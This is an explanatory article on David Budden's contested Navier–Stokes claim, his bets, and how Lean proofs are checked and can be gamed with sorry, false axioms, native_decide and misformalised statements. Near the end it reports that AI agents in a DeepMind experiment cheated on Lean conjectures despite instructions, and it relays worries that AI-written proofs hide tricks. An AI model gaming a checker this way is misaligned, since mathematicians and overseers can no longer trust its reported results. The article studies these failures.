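# David Budden's public bets on his Navier–Stokes claim

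## What did Budden claim to have solved?

David Budden, an engineer and company founder, announced in December 2025 that he had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and he publicly bet money that he was right. The problem is whether the equations for the flow of water and air always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, or whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Budden had worked with ChatGPT, and he posted code as evidence. The code was in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step.

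The fullest account of Budden's career comes from a video talk, Learning Library's *Preventing LLM-Induced Psychosis at Work*. The title reflects the speaker's opinion, and the speaker cites no medical evidence about Budden. The speaker introduces him as a former director of engineering at Google DeepMind who is now founder and chief executive of a company whose name appears in the automatic transcript as "Pingu". That name is unconfirmed, because the transcript also spells Budden's surname four different ways.

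A second source links Budden to DeepMind. In early January 2026, Freeman (2026), a newcomer to the Lean community's forum, asked in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* where people were discussing the matter. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that Budden "was once associated with DeepMind", without saying what position he held. *David Budden*, a profile by the Australian outlet Business News, describes a man of that name with a doctorate in computer vision and artificial intelligence, a 2014 world title in robot soccer and a postdoctoral position at MIT. It does not mention DeepMind and may concern someone else.

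Buzzard thought people took the claim seriously at first because of the DeepMind connection, since DeepMind was known to be working on Navier–Stokes. Weeks earlier, Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* (2025) had covered research on such breakdowns by a team that included DeepMind staff. But Eric Wieser, a contributor to Lean's mathematical library, pointed out in Freeman's thread that Budden was not an author of DeepMind's paper on the subject.

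### The equations and Clay's four statements

The unknowns are the fluid's velocity u(x, t), which has three components at every point x and time t, and its pressure p(x, t). For an incompressible fluid of constant density, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0

A starting velocity u(x, 0) = u₀(x) completes the problem.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, per unit of mass. The left side is the parcel's acceleration. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which velocity changes at a fixed point, and the advection term (u · ∇)u is the further change as the parcel moves to places where the fluid has a different velocity. The right side is the sum of the forces. Pressure pushes fluid from high-pressure areas to low-pressure ones (−∇p), friction inside the fluid pulls each parcel's velocity towards the average around it (νΔu, where ν is the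 viscosity), and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out.

A function is smooth if one can differentiate it any number of times. Breakdown means that a smooth solution stops existing at some finite time, typically because the velocity grows without limit at some point. Proving or excluding breakdown would show whether the equations always have the kind of solution that their users take for granted, but it would not give engineers a formula for turbulence. *Navier-Stokes Equation*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's introduction for general readers, describes the existence and uniqueness of solutions as the most basic questions without a proof.

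According to *Navier--Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), the main difficulty lies in the advection term, through which the velocity affects its own evolution and can steepen its own gradients. Viscosity smooths those gradients, and a short calculation shows why it is hard to tell which effect wins. If u(x, t) is a solution without outside force and λ is greater than 1, then λu(λx, λ²t) is also a solution, which describes the same flow made λ times smaller and λ times faster. Its kinetic energy, the integral of the squared velocity up to a constant factor, is λ times lower. A violent event can therefore shrink and speed up while its energy falls, so the known bound on a flow's total energy does not rule it out. In two dimensions, the rescaled flow has the same energy as the original, and mathematicians had proved by the 1960s that smooth solutions always exist.

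In 2016, Terence Tao replaced the advection term with an averaged version that still conserves energy, and proved that the altered equations can break down. A proof that the true equations never break down must therefore use some property that Tao's version lacks.

Clay's official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, leaves solvers some room. A proof of any one of four statements answers the problem:

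- **(A)** In open space, with no outside force, every smooth incompressible starting flow that fades fast enough at a distance has a smooth solution for all time, with bounded energy.
- **(B)** The same holds in a periodic box, where the flow repeats itself in every direction and so has no far distance to worry about.
- **(C)** In open space, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth force, both fading fast enough, for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time.
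- **(D)** The same kind of failure occurs in a periodic box.

The first two are versions of regularity, the last two of breakdown. They are not exact opposites, since (A) concerns flows without a force and (C) allows one. Tomas Skrivan, who was trying to write the problem in Lean, noted in Freeman's thread that (A) and (C) could both be true, because unforced flows might all stay smooth while some forced flow breaks down. Saying that someone has "solved Navier–Stokes" therefore doesn't specify which statement they proved.

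### What Budden announced, and when

It is undocumented which of the four statements Budden claimed to have proved. The best clue comes from Freeman, a forum user, who described the claim as a Lean proof that the equation is "well behaved". That suggests regularity, but it is Freeman's paraphrase. The $10,000 bet, as another user quoted it in the thread, refers to a solution to the "Navier-Stokes Smoothness and Existence problem", a common name for the problem that fits either answer. Skrivan also reported that Budden said he was using a public Lean version of the problem, which joins existence and breakdown with an "or".

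Budden more likely claimed to have proved regularity than breakdown, but the evidence is thin. The difference matters somewhat in hindsight because the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026, which Quanta Magazine reported on, is a proof of breakdown.

The speaker in the Learning Library video says that Budden released his Lean code over the weekend of 20 December 2025. Buzzard recalled that non-compiling Lean code appeared on the first day of the affair. If both are right, Budden announced his claim that same weekend. The bets existed by then or very soon after. The description of *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025), a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, mentions Budden's bet with Marcus Hutter and Isaac King. The question's creator was already clarifying the rules on 21 December.

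The video's transcript gives "December first" as the promised date for the full proof. That day had passed before the weekend in question, so the speaker or the transcription software probably made a mistake. A reasonable guess is 31 December, which would match the $10,000 bet, under which Budden had to upload a paper during 2025 to arXiv, the public server where mathematicians post papers before peer review.

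Budden was at least partly open about using AI. According to the Learning Library speaker, he published equations he had produced with ChatGPT 5.2 (apparently the Pro version, though the transcript is garbled here) and shared some of his prompts. The speaker criticized Budden for asking the model to check his work in a way that invited agreement, instead of asking it to attack the argument. The speaker does not quote the prompts and claims no expertise in mathematics. It is unknown how much of the reasoning came from Budden and how much from ChatGPT.

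### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement (the theorem as written in Lean) and a proof. Authors usually write the proof as a series of commands, which a part of Lean called the elaborator expands into a complete chain of logical steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that chain against fixed rules to catch any false proofs caused by bugs in the elaborator. A file compiles if all of it passes without errors.

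Lean's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the file, which makes it attractive to someone without a reputation in the field, or with a proof from a chatbot. A week after Budden's announcement, Jason Rute (2025) observed in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that outsiders to mathematics were starting to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct. He warned that the Lean community had no clear guidance on what such a proof of an important theorem would have to look like.

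The kernel checks that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses, which are statements that a Lean file assumes without proof. The kernel can have bugs, though they are rare. Mario Carneiro, a logician who builds tools for checking Lean itself, found one in May 2025, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It is far easier to get a worthless file past the kernel by assuming too much or proving the wrong statement than by exploiting a bug.

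The crudest way to assume too much in a Lean proof is to use `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof step. The line `theorem oops : 2 = 3 := by sorry` compiles, with a warning, because `sorry` uses an axiom that, according to the Lean reference manual, "can be used to prove anything". Authors often use it to outline a long proof before filling in the parts. Lean doesn't always give the warning. In April 2025 Wang Jingting found that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, were invalid. They relied on a bug that made an older version of Lean fill a gap with `sorry` in some cases without warning.

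An author can also declare an axiom openly, and then Lean gives no warning. If a file contained the axiom that the speed of every fluid flow stays below some finite limit, regularity would follow by known theorems and the kernel would accept each step, but the proof would have assumed the whole difficult part of the Navier–Stokes problem. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, cautions that false axioms undermine any proof built on them. Lean supplies three axioms that experts know to be consistent, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. Rute would not forbid additional ones, and he could imagine a sound proof that takes an important earlier result as an axiom because it is too hard to verify in Lean. But in his view each axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

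The command `native_decide` is a subtler case. It proves claims that a program can decide by a finite calculation, such as whether a large number is prime. Lean compiles and runs the calculation, then accepts the result through an extra axiom. The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so the proof depends on the entire compiler being correct. In October 2023 Carneiro used `native_decide` to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows, without the extra axiom appearing in the list of axioms.

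Lean users disagree about how much this matters. Rute argued in Freeman's thread that `native_decide` has practical uses and can serve as a first step. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it a yellow flag rather than a red one, but thought anyone who claims a famous conjecture must meet the highest standard. On *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, the creator ruled that a proof resting on an unsound axiom from `native_decide` would count as incomplete. Glazer's position seems right for a Millennium problem, because nobody should have to trust a compiler to accept the proof.

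In principle, an audit of the axioms reveals all of this, but it does not reveal a wrong formal statement. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, not against the theorem the author had in mind. A flawless proof can therefore pass even if the formal statement does not express that theorem, an error called misformalisation. Morrison (2025), in *Zulip Chat Archive*, gave a simple example from geometry. A definition was meant to require that an object be smooth, but it asked only for *some* statement labelled "is smooth", not for a proof of that statement. Lean would accept the object even if the statement was "1 + 1 = 3".

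Even careful people can easily make such slips when stating the Navier–Stokes problem. On 3 January 2026 Skrivan posted a draft formal statement in Freeman's thread and listed some doubts about it. His draft requires the starting flow to be smooth and to fade at a distance, but not to be incompressible. Any solution must be incompressible at every later moment and join smoothly onto the starting flow, so a starting flow that violates incompressibility has no solution. "Breakdown" in the draft's sense then follows from an elementary argument about the first instant, regardless of how real fluids behave later. A Lean proof of it could compile with no `sorry`, no added axiom and no `native_decide`.

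## Who took the bets, and on what terms?

In his best-documented bet, Budden staked $10,000 that he would upload a paper solving the Navier–Stokes problem to arXiv by the end of 2025. To win, he also needed the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise the solution. The bet did not depend on Lean code. Marcus Hutter and Isaac King bet against him. The $10,000 bet was probably with one or both of them, but no source says so directly.

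### The takers

Marcus Hutter and Isaac King appear as Budden's counterparties in the Manifold question *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*. Its creator listed six possible outcomes and noted beside "Validated as correct" that Budden "Wins his bet with" the two men. The note gives no sum, odds or date. The singular "bet" suggests one agreement with both men, though it could be shorthand for two.

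Hutter is a computer scientist known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Since 2006 he has sponsored the Hutter Prize, which pays people who find better ways to compress a large sample of Wikipedia. He joined DeepMind, Budden's former employer, in 2019. King is probably the man of that name who is well known for writing questions on Manifold, but the question's creator gave only his name.

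The terms of the $10,000 bet come from Freeman's thread on the Lean forum. Tomas Skrivan posted a link to the Manifold question there on 2 January 2026. Forty-five minutes later Timothy Chow, a mathematician, raised a problem with a clause of "the $10,000 bet", as if his readers knew which bet he meant, so he was probably discussing the bet with Hutter and King. But he may have mentioned the sum to distinguish this bet from another. In that case either Hutter or King could have taken the $10,000 bet while the other made a separate bet of unknown size.

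The speaker in the Learning Library video also gives the figure of $10,000 and says Budden bet that amount, but doesn't name a taker. This is the only evidence of whose stake the figure refers to. The odds are undocumented; if they were even, the other side also risked $10,000.

| Bet or offer | Other party | Sum | Condition | Deadline | Judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet discussed in Freeman's thread | Probably Hutter, King or both | $10,000 from Budden; other stake and odds unknown | Budden uploads a solution to arXiv and Clay recognises it | Upload by 31 December 2025; none known for Clay's decision | Clay | Apparently accepted |
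| Bet mentioned on Manifold (may be the same bet) | Hutter and King | Unknown | A correct solution; exact terms unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Accepted by about 21 December 2025 |
| Reward or donation that Eric Wieser mentioned | Unknown | $10,000, or $1,000 to charity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently an offer |
| Bet that Chow suggested | None | $1 million | Budden's claim is correct, with Lean as the arbiter | None | An independent third party | Only an idea |

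There is no documented third taker. Several people on the forum discussed the terms in detail, but none reported having money at stake. Users also bet on Budden's proof through the Manifold question, but with play money, so their positions do not belong in a dollar total.

### The $1,000 donation and the $45,000 total

On 2 January, Wieser wrote on the forum that engaging with Budden "at the right time" could bring in a $10,000 reward, or at least a $1,000 donation to charity. He thought the money might make it worthwhile, even if it was a poor use of an academic's time. He did not say who would pay, what someone would have to do for the money or which charity would benefit. Nobody in the thread asked, and no further details were found.

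It seems more plausible that Wieser meant a reward for finding an error in the proof, offered by Budden or someone else, than that he meant the $10,000 bet. The donation would then have been a smaller consolation. Wieser was describing money that a reader could still earn, but the deadline for Budden's upload had passed two days earlier, and Budden was unlikely to accept a new bet on something he had already failed to do. This is a guess from one sentence, and the donation may never have been more than an offer.

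Budden's bets reportedly total about $45,000, but only $10,000 of that has a source. Adding everything Wieser mentioned brings the sum to $21,000, though this combines an accepted bet with what appears to be an offer. Also counting a matching $10,000 from the other side brings it to $31,000, which is still $14,000 short of the reported total.

There are two obvious explanations for the gap. Hutter or King may have made a separate, larger bet whose terms are undocumented, in which case Budden could have lost most or all of the $45,000. Or the $10,000 bet may have had uneven odds. If the other side had staked $35,000 against Budden's $10,000, the pot would have been exactly $45,000, but Budden would have risked only $10,000. Without the terms, the total should not be read as the amount Budden had at risk.

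### The wording of the $10,000 bet

The one sentence of the agreement that Chow quoted begins "DB bets that he will upload a paper to arXiv.org". The initials suggest a written agreement that had already named its parties.

The bet was on what Budden himself would do, so somebody else's solution, such as the breakdown proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026, could not win it for him. However, the quoted sentence did not require him to find the proof without help. A correct proof written by ChatGPT would have counted if Budden had uploaded it.

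He also had to upload a paper. The Lean files he posted online could not have met this condition by themselves, even if they had compiled without errors. They could have supported a paper, and a complete Lean proof would have made experts much more willing to read it.

The upload had to take place "during the calendar year 2025". The quoted sentence does not specify a time zone. If Budden made the bet around the weekend of 20 December, when he probably announced his claim, he had less than two weeks to write up a solution to a Millennium problem. That deadline was reasonable only if he believed the mathematics was finished.

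Finally, the paper had to be one that "provides a solution" to the problem, so claiming a solution was not enough. With the Clay Mathematics Institute as the judge, a proof of either regularity or breakdown would have qualified, because its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) applies the standard evaluation to a resolution of Navier–Stokes in either direction.

Mirek Olšák, another participant in the thread, summarised the bet as requiring Budden to submit a proof to arXiv and Clay to recognise "that paper" as a solution. The sentence that Chow quoted does not include the second condition. Chow replied to Olšák about the first condition and did not dispute the second, so Olšák's account is probably right. But it is a paraphrase, and the exact wording could matter a good deal.

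### Does a rejected paper count as an upload?

Chow worried that the bet might collapse for what he called a "silly" reason, trouble getting a paper onto arXiv. Moderators look at each submission before it appears, and an author who is new to a subject may need an endorser, an established arXiv author who vouches for the newcomer. Chow had waited weeks for moderators to release some of his own papers, had sometimes struggled to find an endorser, and had heard of reasonable papers being turned away. An outsider claiming to have solved a Millennium problem could expect at least as much trouble.

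Ruben Van de Velde asked whether the bet required Budden to upload the paper in 2025 or to have it published in 2025. Chow then quoted the sentence and saw no problem if Budden started the upload in 2025 and arXiv released the paper in 2026. This seems right, because Budden would have done his part on time and had no control over how quickly the moderators worked.

The terms are less clear if arXiv rejects the paper. Olšák argued that the bet did not strictly require arXiv to accept it. On his reading, Budden would win if he submitted a solution in December, had it rejected, published the same solution elsewhere and eventually won Clay's recognition. Chow found this reasonable but pointed out that the agreement used the word "upload", not "submit". One could just as reasonably hold that a paper that never appears on arXiv has not been uploaded there.

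Uploading a paper to arXiv can mean two things. Authors upload their files before submitting them, so technically the upload is complete before any moderator sees the paper. But in ordinary speech, people who say they have uploaded a paper to arXiv mean that others can read it there.

The purpose of the clause is a better guide, but it supports both readings. If the aim was to test whether Budden had a solution in 2025, a moderator's mistake should not cost him $10,000. But a public copy on arXiv would also record what he had by the deadline. Without one, he could in principle submit a flawed paper in December, repair it over the following years and claim that the final proof was the one he had submitted. Olšák's reading is fair only if Budden could produce a reliable dated copy and show that the essential argument had not changed.

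The disagreement would change who wins only if arXiv rejected a correct solution, which is unlikely. If the rejected paper was wrong, Clay would never recognise it and Budden would lose on either reading. The takers could then collect as soon as arXiv rejected the paper on Chow's reading, but would have to wait for Clay on Olšák's.

Kevin Buzzard thought the discussion was off-topic, since the arXiv paper did not exist and there was no Lean code to talk about.

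### Clay as the judge

Neither Budden nor the takers could have asked the Clay Mathematics Institute to decide the bet, although it is an obvious choice of judge because it set the problem and has no stake in the bet. Its rules forbid anyone affiliated with it to accept "invitations, requests or demands" to recognise a proposed solution, and it does not accept solutions sent to it directly. *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, a short summary on its website, adds that the institute will give no guidance beyond the published document. There is no evidence that anyone asked it to take part.

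Clay's rules date from September 2018 and describe a slow process. A solution must first appear in a "Qualifying Outlet", which normally means a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. The publication must have a named editorial board, an editor who knows the field well enough to find suitable referees, and a published refereeing process. MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature, must also list it. arXiv does not referee papers, so uploading one there would not normally start the process.

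Clay can relax these conditions if experts of its choosing advise that a published solution is probably correct. It awarded a Millennium Prize for arXiv papers under an earlier version of the rules. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture there in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years checking the proof and publishing the details, and Clay announced the prize in March 2010.

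At least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians around the world must come to accept the solution. Clay judges acceptance by what independent researchers publish about the work, how much attention it gets at conferences and which awards it receives. Clay expects to notice any serious candidate, since a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable". If it decides that the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. The committee reports "within a reasonable time", and Clay decides whether to award the prize only after it receives the report.

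The rules have no separate step called recognition, so it is unclear what Clay would have to do for Budden to win. The most natural reading is that Clay would have to award him the prize. On a looser reading, it would only have to determine that mathematicians generally accept the solution, which it must do before appointing a committee. Either step requires the two-year wait.

Clay's response to the OpenAI proof shows why "recognition" needed a definition. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* dates OpenAI's announcement to 8 September 2026. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it also referred readers to the prize rules and called the process "deliberately unhurried". A bettor could argue that this was recognition, or that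 "apparently" was too cautious to count. Under its rules, Clay cannot award a prize for that proof before September 2028.

### The earliest win and the date of a certain loss

If Budden had uploaded a correct paper on 20 December 2025, and Clay had agreed to treat arXiv as a Qualifying Outlet for it, the two years would have ended on 20 December 2027. Clay's committee would still have needed time, so Budden could not have won the prize before the last days of 2027, and 2028 would have been more realistic.

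Normal journal publication would have taken longer. If refereeing had taken one year, which would be quick for a proof of this importance, the waiting period would have run until about the end of 2028 and a decision could have come in 2029. A bet against Budden could therefore have stayed open for three years or more if he was right.

He could lose much faster, by uploading nothing before midnight on 31 December 2025. Even with no agreed time zone, that deadline had passed everywhere by noon UTC on 1 January 2026. Chow and Olšák began to argue about moderation the next day, but their argument mattered only if Budden had submitted something that arXiv had not yet released.

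A wrong paper would have caused the takers more trouble than no paper. Experts might have found the error within days, but Clay would not have announced that the paper had failed. Clay keeps its deliberations confidential, normally for fifty years, and owes no explanation to people whose solutions it evaluates. It can also reconsider a rejection if new information comes to light, after a further wait of two years. Whether the agreement set a final date for Clay's recognition is undocumented. If it did not, Budden could have uploaded a flawed paper on 31 December and claimed for years that he had not yet lost.

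## Could a Lean proof have decided the bets?

A compiled Lean file alone could not have decided a bet on Budden's claim, because the formal statement he reportedly used did not express the Navier–Stokes problem. The $10,000 bet depended on Clay, not on Lean, but Budden had promised a Lean proof, and the Manifold question was about one. In Freeman's thread, Timothy Chow suggested a much larger bet decided by Lean. He thought it might push Lean users to agree on how to judge claims about famous open problems.

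The statement came from LeanDojo, a project that develops AI tools for Lean. In *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, Joseph (2025) announced LeanDojo's collection of formal statements for all seven problems. He warned that he was not a mathematician and asked readers to report mistakes.

### Two faults in the LeanDojo statement

In LeanDojo's file, a solution was a bundle of data. It contained a velocity, a pressure, a time T until which the solution lasts, and a domain, meaning the set of points and times at which the equations must hold. If p stands for one choice of starting flow and other data, the whole statement had this form:

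(for every p, Existence(p)) or (for some p, Breakdown(p))

Existence(p) meant that p has a solution with T = ∞, but the file declared T to be a real number, and infinity is not a real number. Lean accepted the comparison because it can convert a real number into a member of a larger system, the real numbers plus infinity. T is still finite after the conversion, so T = ∞ is false for every solution. Even a fluid at rest, which stays at rest forever if undisturbed, had no solution for all time in LeanDojo's sense.

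Tomas Skrivan spotted this on 2 January 2026 but couldn't write the proof because he was on his phone. Mirek Olšák posted one 75 minutes later. The proof assumes that a solution with T = ∞ exists, unpacks the definition and calls `simp`, Lean's automatic simplifier, which finds the contradiction. It takes four commands, and Eric Wieser suggested that `nofun` alone would do.

The second fault was in the domain. Breakdown(p) meant, roughly, that some solution lasts until a finite time and no solution lasts longer. The domain was supposed to cover all of space from time 0 to T, but Joseph had entered this as a default value, which anyone can override. Skrivan pointed out that someone could use the empty set instead. The equation of motion, incompressibility and smoothness only have to hold inside the domain, and an empty domain has no points where they could fail.

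Olšák turned this into a proof of about a dozen lines. It takes any solution that supposedly cannot last longer, keeps the velocity and pressure, empties the domain and replaces T with T + 1. The new bundle meets every condition and lasts longer, so there was no breakdown. Shortly after midnight he posted the complete file as his own "solution" of the Navier–Stokes problem and joked that people should forget Budden and invest in his AI company, if he had one.

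### What the faults would have meant for a bet

Olšák had proved that both halves of the statement are false, regardless of how real fluids behave. Someone who bet that Budden would prove the statement in Lean would therefore have lost even if Budden had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example with a correct proof of breakdown such as OpenAI's. Only a bug in Lean or a false axiom could have produced a proof of the statement.

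An author could have added a false axiom in good faith. Mathematicians have long known that sufficiently gentle flows without outside force stay smooth for ever. An author could have taken this theorem as an axiom and written it with LeanDojo's definition of existence. The axiom would be false because no solution under that definition lasts for ever. Combined with Olšák's first proof, it would give a contradiction, from which the full statement follows.

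A bet on either half of the statement alone would have been too easy to win. Olšák's second proof shows that no flow ever breaks down in LeanDojo's sense, which sounds much like the regularity result that Budden seems to have claimed. Olšák's first proof would have won a bet on disproving regularity.

Repairing only the first fault would have made things worse, because anyone could then have proved regularity. With T = ∞ allowed and the domain empty, every starting flow would have had a "solution" for all time. Skrivan warned in Joseph's thread in March 2025 that "you can claim $1M by setting domain to an empty set", but the empty-domain fault was still there nine months later. LeanDojo had meanwhile rated one of its Navier–Stokes formulations five out of five for completeness, which Elliot Glazer called irresponsible.

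### The trouble with "regularity or breakdown"

Correcting both definitions would not have been enough, because the "or" is also a problem. If breakdown were the exact opposite of regularity, the statement would have the form "P or not P", which is true for every P in standard logic. Lean's library already contains a proof of this, so someone could prove the statement without knowing anything about fluids.

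The statement "(A) or (C)" is trivial to prove, even though Clay's unforced (A) and forced (C) are not exact opposites. If (A) is false, some unforced flow breaks down. Zero counts as a smooth force, so that flow is also an example of (C), at least for its own viscosity. Speeding up a flow by a factor a gives a flow of a fluid with a times the viscosity, so the example extends to every other viscosity. At least one of (A) and (C) must therefore be true, but this argument doesn't show which. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the current guide to LeanDojo's collection, refers to a Lean proof along these lines.

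Mario Carneiro had raised the logical objection in March 2025. Kim Morrison replied that a solver has to pick a side to win the prize. Johan Commelin added that a valid proof must therefore begin with `Or.inl` or `Or.inr`, the Lean terms for proving the left or right side of an "or". That rule works, but it restricts the form of the proof rather than the statement being proved. Lean's kernel would accept a proof that ignored the rule, so a person would have to check that the proof followed it.

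Writing each alternative as a separate theorem is simpler, and LeanDojo eventually did so. Olšák reported the faults on 3 January 2026, and LeanDojo closed the empty-domain loophole in April. It removed the "or" in June, put it back in July and removed it again in September. A bet on "the LeanDojo statement" with no fixed date would have been impossible to win in January and, apparently, trivial to win by June.

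### Skrivan's replacement

Skrivan posted his version in Freeman's thread on 3 January. Its equations must hold at every point in space and at every time after the start, with no adjustable domain or end time T. This rules out both of Olšák's tricks. He wrote regularity and breakdown as two theorems, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

The draft had its own mistakes. It didn't require the starting flow to be incompressible, and it limited how fast the force may vary in space but not in time, although Clay restricts both. Skrivan wasn't sure whether the equations should hold at time zero. Lean's ordinary derivative at a given time depends on values just before and just after it, and a flow that starts at time zero has no earlier values.

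After Wieser quoted Clay's official wording, Skrivan decided to write out all four alternatives. That evening he submitted them to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems in Lean. Yaël Dillies, one of its reviewers, had warned him that the review might take a while.

The collection now has a Navier–Stokes file with (A) to (D) as four separate theorems. The documentation, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, does not mention Skrivan, but the theorem names are those in his draft with endings added, so the file very probably developed from his submission. The file requires the starting flow to be incompressible and restricts the force in both space and time. It uses a one-sided derivative at time zero, which settles his question about that point. LeanDojo instead now imposes the equations only after time zero.

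The new file could still be wrong. *Formal Conjectures*, the collection's own guide, warns that formal statements can contain subtle inaccuracies, and Dillies admitted accepting wrong ones the week before Skrivan's submission. Wieser recommended adding known results about the equations to the file. An AI system would probably prove those long before it made progress on the open problem, and might expose errors in the definitions in the process.

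### Would experts have caught a trick?

Skrivan worried that Budden might post a long file that compiled and looked like serious mathematics, but in which the AI that wrote it had hidden one of these tricks. He thought this could damage Lean's reputation. Eric Vergo, another participant, thought such behaviour was likely because reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting proofs accepted by any means. A later experiment supports their concern. According to The Next Web, DeepMind ran 100 AI agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% cheated although the researchers had told them not to.

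Kevin Buzzard did not expect much damage to Lean's reputation. He wrote that people had already posted plenty of nonsense in Lean and that the Lean community had never endorsed LeanDojo's collection. Jason Rute was confident that experts would quickly reduce any claimed proof of a Millennium problem to either real mathematics or "trivial broken Lean". He also doubted that a journal or prize committee would announce a solution before the Lean community was satisfied. He worried more about lesser theorems that nobody would examine so closely.

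For a famous problem, Rute was probably right. Olšák finished both proofs less than three hours after Skrivan's first message. In November 2026, Lean users certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis one day after its release. But the empty-domain fault remained for about a year after Skrivan had described it in public. Experts find such errors quickly once they have a reason to look, such as a Millennium claim. If a bet paid out as soon as a file compiled, they might not have even a few hours to check it.

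### What a Lean-judged bet must fix in advance

The two sides must first agree on an exact formal statement. The usual method is a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Someone other than the prover should write this file. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, explains that the Riemann proof was easier to trust because the definition of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so the prover could not tailor it to the proof.

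For Navier–Stokes, the challenge file should contain all four of Clay's alternatives, and a proof of any one should win. Both sides should first test the definitions on easy cases, such as a fluid at rest, which would have exposed LeanDojo's first fault at once. They should also agree on what happens if someone finds a mistake in the formalisation after the bet has begun. Cancelling the bet seems fairest, but a human judge would have to decide whether a short proof exploits such a mistake or is merely clever.

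A bet on a formal theorem also differs from a bet on a paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof of breakdown. If so, the Lean proof would still be enough to win a bet on the formal statement, but it would not show that the written argument is correct.

LeanDojo's current rules are a good model for which axioms to allow. They forbid `sorry` and permit only Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one is a technical rule about grouping equivalent objects. These rules exclude `native_decide` and any theorem from the literature that the author hasn't proved in Lean. This is strict, but otherwise the two sides could argue for months over whether an assumed theorem was correctly stated.

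The bet must also name the versions of Lean and Mathlib. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recalls how updates to Lean used to break existing definitions and theorems. According to Rute, Budden complained of a similar problem, that the version on his computer was incompatible with the one in Lean's web editor. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the guide to its Lean proofs, names the exact version of Lean to use. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded the versions of both Lean and Mathlib and confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones. Because the named version may contain bugs, the terms should also say whether a proof still counts if a repaired version rejects it.

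Last, the two sides need to choose a checker. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, checks that a submitted proof establishes the theorem in the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms. Comparator was barely ready when Budden made his claim. In late December 2025, Rute described it as at best a beta version and did not know whether anyone used it. Money also gives people a reason to attack the checker. Violeta Hernández recalled in the same discussion that when someone proposed automatic rewards for Lean proofs, the community immediately found ways to cheat.

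The Riemann proof went through much stricter checks. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools then compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. A bet could require the same checks, and a waiting period before payment to give experts time to examine the file.

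## What did Budden publish, and how were the bets settled?

Budden published pieces of Lean code but no complete proof, and there is no trace of the arXiv paper that the $10,000 bet depended on. He almost certainly lost that bet when 2025 ended. There is no record of whether he paid.

The best account of the code is Jason Rute's message of 3 January 2026 in Freeman's thread. Rute counted two files that Budden had posted on separate occasions, another that Budden had shared privately with Elliot Glazer, and at least one screenshot.

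### The first file

The first file probably appeared on the weekend of 20 December 2025, and it did not compile. Mirek Olšák wrote in Freeman's thread that, given the number of errors, he suspected nobody had tried to run Lean on it. He imagined that someone had asked a chatbot to translate a mathematical document into Lean. Rute described the early files as circular, with many axioms and other assumptions.

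A circular proof assumes what it is supposed to establish, and an author can write one in Lean without declaring an axiom. The author can put the assumption in the theorem, as in "if the speed stays bounded, the flow stays smooth", or in the definition of a solution, so that only flows with the desired property count as solutions. Someone who audits only the axioms will miss both. Rute did not say which kinds of assumption Budden had made.

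One line that drew particular attention reportedly used `native_decide` to prove that exp(−2) is less than 0.14. The inequality is true, since exp(−2) is about 0.135, but `native_decide` cannot prove it. The command needs a procedure that always ends in a yes or a no. Mathlib defines a real number through an infinite sequence of closer and closer fractions, and no procedure can compare every pair of such sequences, because with two equal numbers it might never finish. Mathlib therefore has no general procedure for the command to run, even though a few terms of each sequence would be enough to tell apart the two numbers in Budden's line.

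Olšák said he objected to this, not to the mere presence of `native_decide`. Another Lean user, Snir Broshi, posted a correct three-line proof. It rewrites exp(−2) as the square of exp(−1), uses Mathlib's bound on exp(−1), which is about 0.3679, and leaves the arithmetic to Lean. So the mistake was easy to fix and did not affect the mathematics. But it supports Olšák's suspicion, because anyone who ran the file would have seen an error at that line.

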